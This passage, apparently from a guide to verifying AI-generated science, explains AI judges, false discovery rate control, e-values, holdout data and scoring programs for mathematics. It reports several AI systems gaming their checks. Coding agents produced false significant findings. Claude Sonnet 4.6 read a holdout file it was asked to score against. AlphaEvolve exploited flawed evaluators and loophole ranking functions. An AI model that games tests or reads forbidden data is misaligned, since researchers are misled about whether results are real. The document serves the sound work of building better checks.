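Comparing candidates directly helped a little. When Bao and colleagues converted separate novelty ratings into preferences between pairs, the results were near chance, partly because the judges gave so many near-identical scores. When the judges compared pairs directly, they agreed with the expert 53% to 61% of the time. But their preferences changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

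### A judge trained on expert preferences

Bao and colleagues then trained their own judge from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, using pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The judge learned to score the preferred hypothesis higher, by a wider margin when the scientist's ratings were further apart. Developers call such a system a *reward model*.

On pairs not used in training, the biology version agreed with scientists 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The best general-purpose reward model agreed with them between 49% and 55% of the time. The researchers note that their model also exceeded the 61% rate at which independent reviewers of conference papers agree with each other. That comparison is rather loose because the reviewers judged whole papers, and each pair of papers usually had different reviewers. The improvement over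 untrained judges is more convincing because those judges did the same task as the model.

Suppose, generously, that the model picks the true candidate from a true and a false one 67% of the time, and that its scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width. In the running example of 100 true candidates among 10,000, a threshold that lets through 5% of the false candidates would accept only about 15 of the true ones, for a precision of 3%. The verifier in the example achieved 15% precision at the same false positive rate. A threshold that discards only the lowest-scoring tenth of the false candidates would lose about three true ones. Such a model is good enough to trim a list or decide the order of testing, but it can't produce a short list of claims to believe.

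### When the judge answers "uncertain"

Letting a lenient judge abstain is one remedy, but *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark for AI systems that verify their own claims, shows how this can mislead. Its pipelines use several AI agents to propose claims, criticise them and try to refute them. The researchers tested five language models on biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of novelty.

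The pipelines often answered "uncertain" instead of giving a verdict. In many conditions they accepted no claims, so the false discovery rate could not be calculated as a share of accepted claims. The formal definition given earlier sets the rate to zero in that case, which would make a useless pipeline look perfect. A pipeline that accepted only two of the 100 true claims in the running example and abstained on everything else would also have a rate of zero.

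The direction of the error depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, while GPT-5.4 labelled nearly every claim valid and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. When a verifier accepts nearly everything, that rate is roughly the share of false claims in the test, so it depends more on the test set than on the model's skill. Replacing the model in a pipeline may therefore switch the verifier from rejecting almost every claim to accepting almost all of them.

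Repeated self-refinement raised the false discovery rate for every model in the benchmark, whereas refinement in Co-Scientist raised the Elo ratings. Both results make sense if revision makes a claim convincing faster than it makes it accurate. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports a more general weakness, that people or generators can raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the science.

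A low false discovery rate is informative only alongside the share of true claims that the judge accepts. *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the expected false discovery rate within a chosen limit. With a limit of 2%, a simple version accepted 47.4% of the true claims, while a version that lowered its confidence whenever its judges disagreed accepted 71.7%. This guarantee on the false discovery rate requires labelled examples that resemble the candidates being judged, and such examples are hard to find for new science.

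### Newer models

The three judges in Bao and colleagues' survey date from 2025, and judges have since improved at some tasks. An older benchmark, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested whether models could find 91 serious errors in 83 published papers, and the best model found about a fifth of them. *Mechanist* (2026) compared three AI research systems by having each reproduce the claims of 16 papers. Three human experts and two newer judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored all 48 attempts with the same rubric. The same system ranked first in the experts' scores and in each judge's scores.

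This is encouraging, but the task was easier than screening hypotheses. The judges assessed finished experiments, which offer more to check than a bare hypothesis. They also only had to rank three systems correctly on average, so errors on individual attempts could cancel out. The agreement with experts that Zhong and colleagues reported also concerned the general quality of models. A pipeline has to decide about single candidates, so its errors can't cancel out in this way.

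Some of the weaknesses found in the 2025 models persisted in later ones. Rubric scores still bunched together in Zhong and colleagues' tests of July 2026, and GPT-5.4, also a 2026 model, was the most permissive of those named in *Propose, Critique, Falsify*. None of these results covers the models released in November 2026, so a builder who uses one should measure how lenient it is and how often it abstains. A few hundred candidates from the pipeline's own generator, with known outcomes, would be enough for a rough estimate.

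### Choosing what to delegate

An AI judge is most useful for narrow questions whose answers can be looked up. It can flag duplicates, find a paper that contradicts an assumption, or notice that a proposed experiment has no control group. People can spot-check these verdicts because each one points to something specific. A verdict that a hypothesis is "novel and promising" gives them nothing to check, so it should influence only the order in which hypotheses are tested.

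Pairwise comparison suits candidates that answer the same question and compete for the same few experiments. The number of comparisons grows quickly, so tournaments run only some of them. In the running example, the 585 candidates that pass stage one form 170,820 pairs, which means 341,640 comparisons if each pair is judged in both orders. Scoring is more practical when candidates address unrelated questions or when each must meet a minimum standard. A builder can also add a few claims with known outcomes to the tournament without identifying them to the judge. If a claim that experiments have refuted finishes near the top, there is little reason to trust the ranking.

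Abstentions need a separate rule. Suppose the judge in the running example accepts 60 true and 100 false candidates, and answers "uncertain" on 35 true and 2,000 false ones. Then 37.5% of the accepted candidates are true, compared with 1.7% of the uncertain ones. By the earlier calculation, if a true claim is worth $10,000 and false acceptances do no harm, a $100 test is worthwhile when a candidate has more than a 1.1% chance of being true. The uncertain group should therefore be tested too, after the accepted one. If a false acceptance costs $10,000, the cutoff is 6.3% and the builder should set the uncertain group aside. Treating every "uncertain" as a rejection by default would discard 35 true claims without considering whether the group was worth testing.

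The most important choice is what evidence to give the judge. A judge with only the generator's information will share many of its blind spots, so it needs evidence that the generator lacked. *CytoCoScientist* (Huo, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology system that runs analyses on real data and reviews the results before they can support a conclusion. In a study of torn aortas, the system withdrew a claim about how DNA folds after this review showed that the data did not support the claim. In a study of lung cancer, it rejected a prediction model that had scored higher than the alternatives but was poorly calibrated.

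*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that an AI agent that produces a result should also routinely run the checks most likely to refute it, such as testing whether a third factor explains the effect or whether a different choice of analysis removes it. Because agents have made these checks practical, the paper proposes treating a result as incomplete until it includes the best attempt to refute it.

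*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, notes that existing benchmarks can't certify a hypothesis when no paper contains the answer, no dataset bears on it and nobody can yet run a test. An AI model can still check whether such a hypothesis contradicts what is known, but only new data can show whether it is true.

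## Testing many hypotheses on data without accumulating false discoveries

Data can settle questions that an AI judge can't, but only if the analyst accounts for how many hypotheses they tried. A statistical test usually starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is no effect, and produces a p-value. When the null hypothesis is true, a sound test gives a p-value of 0.05 or less one time in twenty. An AI agent that runs 100 independent tests on noise therefore has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result.

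### How sound tests give false findings

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect. Each dataset described 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme, with nine outcomes such as earnings and self-rated health at two dates. They asked four AI agents to explore the data and report one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of runs, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, and the worst of the four in 98%.

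The agents could get a false positive without cheating. Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 tests, even before an agent picks a subgroup or adjusts the model. If those tests were independent and there were no real effects, at least one p-value would be 0.05 or less 60% of the time.

Even a mild preference for good-looking results can produce extra false positives. Suppose an agent has two analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports the second. If there is no effect, it reports the first analysis half the time overall but nearly always when *p* is small. As a result, among the runs in which it reports the first analysis, 9.75% have a *p* of 0.05 or less, rather than 5%, even though the test itself is sound.

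Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried. This did not solve the problem, because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

Unlike a human analyst, an AI agent can start again with no memory of what it found. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the agent's p-values. They rerun the agent on random subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the analysis it originally reported, both overall and on subsamples where that analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the reported one. If the second rate is twice the first, they double the reported p-value, so 0.03 becomes 0.06. In their simulations, this brought false positives down to near 5%. The method works only if the agent picks the same analysis fairly often, so it suits a narrow question better than an open-ended request such as "find me something interesting".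 It also can't correct for a person who rewrites the prompt after seeing the results.

Agents do not always search for significant results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that when two coding agents were told to look for the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis, the share of significant negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. The hypothesis in that task was fixed, whereas the agents in the simulated trial could choose theirs, which may explain the difference.

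Researchers often guard against selective analysis by preregistering, or committing to an analysis plan before they collect data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out a gap in this defence when a language model does the measuring, for example by judging from food diaries whether people ate less. A researcher can run the model, look at the answer and revise the analysis as often as they like. The paper proposes preregistering for a model that nobody can run yet.

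### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, simulated an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 (10%) are true. With a fixed significance threshold of 0.05, the system found 64% of the true effects (128) but also accepted about 5% of the 1,800 false hypotheses (about 90), so 41% of its discoveries were false.

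The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. That would lower it to 0.000025 here and make even one false discovery unlikely, but at the cost of many true ones. A laboratory that plans to retest its discoveries anyway can usually tolerate a few errors, as long as it knows roughly what share to expect. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that limits this share, the false discovery rate:

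1. Choose a target rate *q*, such as 5%.
2. Sort all *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the p-value in position *k* with the threshold *k* × *q* / *m*.
4. Find the last position where the p-value is at or below its threshold.
5. Accept every claim up to and including that position.

The table applies it to ten p-values with a target of 5%.

| Position | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? |
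|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.760 | 0.050 | No |

The last "yes" is in position 5, so the procedure accepts the first five claims. This includes the third, even though its p-value is above its own threshold. Without correction, seven claims would pass, and with the Bonferroni correction, only two would.

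To see why this works, suppose all ten claims are false. On average, 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 of their p-values would be 0.025 or less. Five actually are, so the estimated share of false discoveries among them is 0.25 / 5 = 5%. The procedure uses the largest cutoff at which this estimate stays within the target.

If the p-values are valid and independent, the false discovery rate is at most *q* times the share of tested claims that are false. The guarantee also covers some kinds of positive dependence. For other kinds of dependence, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that dividing *q* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m* is enough. With ten tests, that sum is 2.93, and only the first claim in the table would survive. The false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions, so a single batch can contain a larger share of errors.

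The analyst has to count every test. If the ten p-values are the lowest of 200 that an agent computed, *m* is 200, the first threshold drops to 0.00025, and no claim passes. Adding easy claims raises the thresholds instead. If the agent adds 90 well-established facts with tiny p-values, the ten doubtful claims move to positions 91 to 100, where the thresholds are 0.0455 and above. All seven claims with p-values below 0.05 then pass. The false discovery rate for the whole batch still meets the target, but all the errors may be among the seven claims of interest. A pipeline should therefore remove known results before it corrects for multiple testing.

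### Hypotheses that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but an agent often proposes its next hypothesis only after seeing the last result. Foster and Stine devised *alpha-investing* for such cases. It treats the tolerance for error as a budget: each test uses up part of it, and each discovery adds some back.

*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) notes that alpha-investing has no general guarantee for the false discovery rate. It controls only the *marginal* rate, which is roughly the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. The two rates can differ greatly. If half of all research campaigns produce one false discovery and nothing else, and the other half produce 99 true discoveries each, the marginal rate is 0.5 / 50, or 1%, but the false discovery rate is 50%. A laboratory that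 will run only one campaign should care about the false discovery rate.

The same paper introduced LORD (Levels based On Recent Discovery), which controls both rates if the p-values are independent. Sargsyan uses a version in which the threshold for test number *t* is

α_*t* = γ_*t* × *W* + (α − *W*) × (the sum of γ_(*t* − τ) over all earlier discoveries)

Here α is the target rate, *W* is the starting budget and τ is the number of the test that produced a given discovery. The γs are a fixed list of fractions that sum to at most 1. The standard list begins with 0.0535 and 0.0116, then declines slowly.

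With α = 0.05 and *W* = 0.005, the first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005, or 0.00027. If the first test makes a discovery, the second threshold is 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.0535, or 0.00247. Sargsyan illustrates the rule with five ways to improve a program that classifies wines:

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
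| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

In the simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, LORD reduced the share of discoveries that were false from 41% to 1.1%, but it also reduced the share of true effects found from 64% to 29%. An average run gave 58 true discoveries and less than one false one, compared with 128 and 90 without correction. LORD was much stricter than its 5% target required, and a laboratory with cheap follow-up tests might reasonably prefer a less cautious method.

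LORD is particularly strict when discoveries are rare. If the first test yields a discovery and the next 99 do not, the threshold for test 101 is about 0.00002. The most promising hypotheses should therefore be tested first, provided that whoever orders them has not seen the test data.

Later methods waste less of the budget. *SAFFRON* (2018) introduced a method of the same name, which estimates how many of the hypotheses are false and uses none of the budget on tests whose p-values fall below a preset cutoff. According to *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), SAFFRON can make more discoveries than an improved version of LORD if many hypotheses are true and their effects are strong. ADDIS, described in *Online error control for platform trials* (2022), also saves budget by discarding the weakest results. The usual proofs assume independent p-values, though *Online False Discovery Rate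 Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends them to cases where nearby tests in the sequence are positively related.

An agent can ignore all of these methods. Sargsyan's system removes that choice by having the only function that can test a hypothesis also compute the threshold and update the budget. A program that skips this step will not compile. Sargsyan also used Lean to check a proof that LORD controls the marginal rate, and the full rate when thresholds do not depend on earlier discoveries.

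### Evidence that allows stopping at any time

Agents also decide when to stop collecting evidence. If there is no real effect, an agent that tests a growing dataset at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will still report an effect about 19% of the time.

An *e-value* avoids this problem. It is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the null. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis, and the e-value is how much money they have afterwards. If the null is true, they can't expect to gain with any strategy, and the chance that their money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. They can therefore check their money after every bet, stop whenever they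 like, and reject the null if they have reached $20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly.

Successive bets multiply. If each e-value is valid given everything that came before it, their product is also an e-value. A common formula for turning a p-value into an e-value is

*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes in advance. With κ = 0.5 this is 1 / (2√*p*), so a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5 and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. The freedom to stop has a price. A single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006, not 0.05, to reach an e-value of 20.

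### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system built on this idea and named after the philosopher Karl Popper. Given a hypothesis such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", one agent proposes a measurable consequence to test. This agent is given the names and descriptions of the available datasets, but not the data itself. A language model then checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent writes and runs the code. POPPER multiplies the e-values from the tests and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1 divided by the permitted false positive rate, so a 10% limit requires a product of at least 10.

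The paper gives this run for ZAP70. The reported totals match κ = 0.5, with the failed third round also counting as 0.5.

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the proteins physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does the gene's activity track related genes? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that change its activity matter? | Test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
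| 4 | Do rare variants affect immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

Huang and colleagues evaluated POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on hypotheses from published research in six fields and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data.

| Test set | False positive rate (limit 10%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Six fields | 10.3% | 63.8% |
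| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% |

On the interleukin-2 task, nine human experts had similar error rates but took almost ten times as long. Replacing e-values with Fisher's method, an older standard formula for combining p-values, raised the false positive rate to between 17% and 31%.

The guarantee also depends on the language model choosing relevant tests, because e-values can't correct for irrelevant ones. It holds only if every null hypothesis that POPPER tests is true whenever ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2. An irrelevant test breaks this requirement because it can find a real effect unrelated to the claim. Without the relevance check, the false positive rate for interleukin-2 rose from 8.2% to 34%. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 78% even with the check.

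POPPER, despite its name, tries to refute the null hypothesis and never refutes the hypothesis itself. An unsuccessful test only halves the product of e-values. A single p-value of one in a million gives an e-value of 500, which outweighs four rounds with no evidence because the product is still about 31 (500 / 16). Shuffled data are also an easy test because shuffling removes every relationship, including the misleading ones that make false hypotheses look true in real data, such as a correlation between two genes that are active in the same cells for unrelated reasons.

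POPPER also limits errors for each hypothesis separately, and Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to future work. At the interleukin-2 rates, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 7. If half of the tested hypotheses are true, 88% of those that pass will be true, but if only 1% are true, as in the running example, about 7% of those that pass will be.

### False discovery control for agents

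A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values, called *e-BH*, can fill this gap. The analyst sorts the *K* e-values from largest to smallest, finds the last position *k* where the e-value is at least *K* / (*k* × *q*), and passes the claims up to that position. The expected share of false claims among those that pass is then at most *q*, however the e-values depend on one another. This is useful when an agent tests many versions of the same idea.

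With ten hypotheses and a target of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 100, but four discoveries need only 25 each. The ZAP70 result, with an e-value of 30.8, would therefore fail on its own but pass if three other hypotheses also reached 25.

Madras and colleagues tested e-BH on agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as whether an image generator draws too many cats of one colour. When the agents relied on their own judgement, between 40% and 95% of their discoveries were false. The researchers then had the agents use half of their queries to explore and half to test what they had found, and applied e-BH to the results. This lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries.

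Part of the loss occurs because e-BH requires the analyst to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance and correct for all of them. The paper's own method, DISCO, corrects only for the hypotheses that the agent actually tests. The tradeoff is that the component that picks the next hypothesis normally receives only a coarse summary of the e-values and never the raw results. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

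Nobody has a complete list of a model's habits, so Madras and colleagues estimated the false discovery rate by retesting each discovery with 100 new queries. This approach is sensible but depends on a steady supply of fresh data, which a biologist with one set of patient records can't generate on demand. The researchers leave data reuse as an open question.

### Holdout data

The simplest way to guard against false discoveries in a fixed dataset is to divide it before the agent sees any of it. The agent explores one part freely, then commits to a claim and a test. A separate program runs that test on the *holdout data*, the part the agent has not seen. If the records in the two parts are independent, nothing the agent did during exploration can bias the result, and only the claims it submits count as tests. The drawback is that exploration and testing each have a smaller sample.

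An agent with access to the holdout file may open it. Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the file was and asked it only to maximise the score on that file, using any validation data it could find. Every working program it wrote read the file. When an operating-system sandbox hid the file from the programs, none succeeded in reading it. With ordinary instructions, the model never tried to read the file, although it still knew the location. Sargsyan tested the sandbox on its own and has not yet connected it to the main system. The sandbox also can't hide public data that come with a software library.

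If the agent revises its claim after seeing a result, a second test on the same holdout records is no longer independent of the first. Sargsyan therefore gives each hypothesis its own slice of the holdout data. With 100,000 records and 2,000 hypotheses, each slice would hold 50 records, enough to detect only large effects. This is another reason to screen hypotheses before testing them.

Neither a holdout nor a corrected threshold can correct for a flawed test. Sargsyan's first design used a test that treated overlapping samples as independent, and a test of this type found an effect in 37% of cases where there was none. A replacement that compares the real result with random reshufflings found a false effect in 4.9% of such cases. Three of the five improvements to the wine classifier had p-values below 0.0001 with the old test. With the new test they ranged from 0.125 to 1, partly because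 each slice of data was small.

Holdout data also share the faults of the dataset they came from. If a hospital used one scanner for sick patients and another for healthy ones, an agent may mistake a difference between the scanners for a sign of illness, and the holdout data will show the same difference.

### Shuffled data and decoys

A *negative control* measures how often a procedure finds something when there is nothing to find. Researchers can create one by shuffling the labels in a dataset, such as which patients received a drug, and rerunning the pipeline. They can also mix in *decoys*, artificial candidates that resemble the real ones but are known to be false. If the pipeline tests equal numbers of real candidates and decoys, and reports 100 of the real candidates and 40 of the decoys as findings, about 40 of those 100 are suspect.

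The 40% figure is an estimate. It is slightly too high if some of the real candidates are true, because only false candidates can produce false findings. If 10% are true, the expected number of false findings is 36. The estimate is too low if the decoys are easier to reject than the false candidates. A count of 40 could also easily have been 30 or 50 by chance.

The control also doesn't identify which 40 findings are wrong, but the pipeline's scores can help narrow them down. If 60 real findings and only three decoys score above a stricter threshold, about 5% of those 60 are probably false. Laboratories that identify proteins by mass spectrometry have long set thresholds this way.

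The control must repeat the entire procedure, including the search. For two published economics experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled which participants had received the treatment, left everything else unchanged, and let the agent choose its analysis from scratch. Shuffling the data after the agent had chosen would test only the analysis it settled on, not the process of choosing it. The data must also look genuine. In the researchers' early experiments, agents noticed that the documentation did not match the subsampled data and spent time trying to explain the difference.

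Good controls can require a lot of computing. An analyst who compares a result with 99 shuffled versions can't get a p-value below 1 in 100. For the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to find a single true claim among 10,000 with a 5% false discovery rate target, that claim needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less, which takes about 200,000 shuffles. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) addresses this by treating each p-value as uncertain when there are few control runs. It offers one rule that strictly controls the false discovery rate and another that finds more effects with a weaker guarantee.

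### When a convincing result is evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that negative controls matter more than ever because AI makes convincing results cheap. Let *T* mean that a result is what it claims to be, and *C* that it looks convincing. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio

Λ = Pr(*C* | *T*) / Pr(*C* | not *T*)

In a well-powered study, a true hypothesis nearly always produces a convincing result, so the strength of the evidence depends mainly on how often a false hypothesis would produce one.

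People tend to underestimate the bottom number because they imagine that a detailed output is one of a million possibilities and could hardly have arisen by chance. But the generator may produce only a small set of plausible outputs, and the researcher may have picked the best of several attempts. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the resulting overestimate *phantom evidence*. In their illustration, 90% of genuine results look convincing and the generator has in effect only 50 different outputs. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a base rate of 1%.

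| Assumption | Pr(*C* given not *T*) | Λ | Chance that the result is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a million possibilities | 0.000001 | 900,000 | 99.99% |
| One of 50 outputs | 0.02 | 45 | 31% |
| Best of 20 attempts, each with 50 outputs | 0.33 | 2.7 | 2.7% |

The last row uses the formula 1 − (1 − 0.02)^20, which assumes that the attempts are independent. After about 35 attempts, at least one spurious result is more likely than not to look convincing. Better graphics or more fluent writing can't help, because neither adds information about the target.

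The algebra is Bayes' rule, as Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge, and the size of the phantom depends on what the audience assumes. A statistician who already compares results with shuffled data was never counting a million possibilities. Kamitani and Shirakawa reply that such comparisons often leave out the search or contain the same data leak as the main analysis. That is a good reason to run controls on the whole procedure, but the size of the phantom still depends on the audience's assumptions.

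The strength of a convincing result as evidence depends on how often such results appear when the target is present relative to when it is absent, not just on how rarely they appear when it is absent. A check that passes 1% of spurious results and 1% of genuine ones is worthless. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that low-powered fields such as psychology and neuroscience must watch both rates, because a harder test also rejects more genuine results.

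A bigger limitation is that "not *T*" covers many ways of being wrong. Shuffling the labels measures how often the pipeline finds a pattern in noise. It doesn't test for cases like the hospital with two scanners, where the pattern is real but the explanation is wrong. Each rival explanation needs its own control, and sometimes nobody can build one, because removing the target would also remove the features that make the result look convincing.

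Even a good control may not be precise enough when true claims are rare. With a base rate of 1%, a precision of 95% requires a likelihood ratio of 1,881. If the procedure accepts 90% of true claims, it can accept only about one false claim in 2,100. To be 95% confident that the procedure meets this limit, a team would need about 6,300 control runs with no false findings. This is practical when each run takes a few seconds of computing, but not when each takes a month of laboratory work.

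## Checking AI-generated mathematics

Mathematics has more reliable checks than any other field, and they usually take computing time rather than months of laboratory work. A program can score a mathematical object the generator has built. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof written in a formal language, while an AI judge and then human experts can check one written in ordinary prose.

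| Checker | What goes in | What a pass guarantees | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring program | An object, or a program that builds one | The object got that score | Objects that exploit a flaw in the scoring, and claims about untested cases |
| Proof assistant | A formal statement and a formal proof | The statement follows from the axioms | A statement nobody intended, and results that are known or trivial |
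| Prose verifier, then experts | A problem and a written proof | Nothing strictly, only that the readers found no serious error | Subtle gaps, false citations and unrecognised earlier work |

### Programs that score a construction

Many problems ask for an object that is as large, small or dense as possible, such as the network with the most links and no triangles. Finding the best one can be very hard, but a short program can measure any that somebody proposes. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve rely on this difference. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the procedure:

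1. The user writes an evaluator, a program that runs a candidate and returns a score.
2. The system starts with a few simple programs that build objects of the right kind.
3. A language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs.
4. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of them go into the next round.

FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of outputs from the language model, while AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands. AlphaEvolve's programs usually search for a mathematical object instead of constructing it directly. Each program has a time limit, such as 100 seconds, so one compute-intensive call to the language model can lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. On 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

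If AlphaEvolve finds a triangle-free network with a record number of links, anyone can count the links, regardless of how the system found it. But the count doesn't show that no better network exists. A high score also means little if the evaluator is flawed. Georgiev and colleagues saw the system exploit evaluators that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function (*x* − 0.505)² − 0.00002 passes all 101 tests, because its lowest tested value is 0.000005. But it is negative at 0.505, halfway between two test points. A random function would rarely be negative only between test points, but a search that keeps whatever scores best may well find one that is. The evaluator can prevent this error by using a limit on the function's slope. This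 function's slope is never steeper than 1.01, and no point is more than 0.005 from a test point, so a value of at least 0.00505 at every test point would rule out negative values in between.

Geometers repair the sharp points of a shape by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To show that the process ends, they look for a ranking function that falls at every step. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that in the first few runs, AlphaEvolve produced functions that used the number of certain objects created so far. That number grows as the process runs, so a function can fall steadily just by decreasing as the number rises, without measuring whether the shape has improved.

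A smoother score often helps the search. Georgiev and colleagues had more success arranging cylinders so that they all touch when they scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting contacts. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) warns that without a smooth score the search tends to stall or exploit loopholes. But a smooth score is a proxy for the real goal, so it is safer to use it only to guide the search, and to accept a candidate only if it passes an exact test that the search did not use.

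A scoring program also can't test infinitely many cases. AlphaEvolve looked for small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite version of three-dimensional space with *p*³ points, where *p* is a prime number. It found a recipe that worked well for many primes. Another Google system, Deep Think, then derived a formula for the size of the sets and wrote a proof in prose:

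*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

This gives 53 of the 125 points when *p* is 5. The formula applies to every prime that is one more than a multiple of four. The researchers compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes, and in one case used a third system, AlphaProof, to turn the prose proof into a Lean proof. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

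### Proofs in prose: the Aletheia run

Most mathematical claims have no score, and the usual evidence for them is a written proof. Aletheia's December 2025 run, described at the start, tested this kind of pipeline on 700 Erdős problems listed as open.

| Check | Candidates left | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's own verifier reads the proof | 212 of 700 | 30% |
| Mathematicians read the proof | 63 of the 200 they could grade | 32% |
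| Mathematicians compare the answer with the intended problem | 13 of 63 | 21% |
| Experts search for earlier solutions | 5 of 13 | 38% |

The AI verifier accepted more than twice as many flawed proofs as correct ones. Its sensitivity is unknown because the mathematicians graded only the proofs it accepted.

The 50 answers that were correct but off target are harder to prevent. A problem stated in one or two sentences often leaves out conditions that specialists take for granted. Suppose the problem is to find a polynomial with whole-number coefficients whose value is prime at every whole number. The constant polynomial *f*(*n*) = 7 meets the stated conditions, but it is trivial. The interesting question is whether a non-constant polynomial can meet them, and none can. If *f*(*n*) is a prime *p*, then *f*(*n* + *p*), *f*(*n* + 2*p*) and so on are all multiples of *p*. They can all be prime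 only if they all equal *p*, and only a constant polynomial takes the same value infinitely often.

A small share of loosely worded problems can account for most of the correct answers. Suppose 60 of 700 problems have a trivial reading, and the generator solves 80% of those but only 2% of the other 640. It then produces 48 worthless correct answers and about 13 useful ones. These rates are invented, but the generator does succeed most often on the easiest questions, and misworded questions are often easy.

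Even a perfect check of the proofs would have accepted the 50 answers from Aletheia that did not address the intended problems. Correcting the wording of the problems first would have taken less work, because each problem has to be interpreted only once and the corrected statement can be used for every later attempt.

Searching the literature took so long partly because, unlike checking a proof, it has no natural end. Someone who finds no earlier solution after a week may have used the wrong keywords, and no number of failed searches can show that a result is new. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, so a solution might well exist in a paper that hardly anyone had read. In February 2026 they reclassified their solution to problem 935 as an independent rediscovery. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which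 a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing it.

### What referees catch

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids some of these difficulties by using problems that its contributors have already solved but not published, so each contributor knows what the problem is meant to say and has a correct answer. When choosing the second set of ten problems, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) first tried several public models on the candidates. They dropped one problem because a model's answer immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper that made the problem easy.

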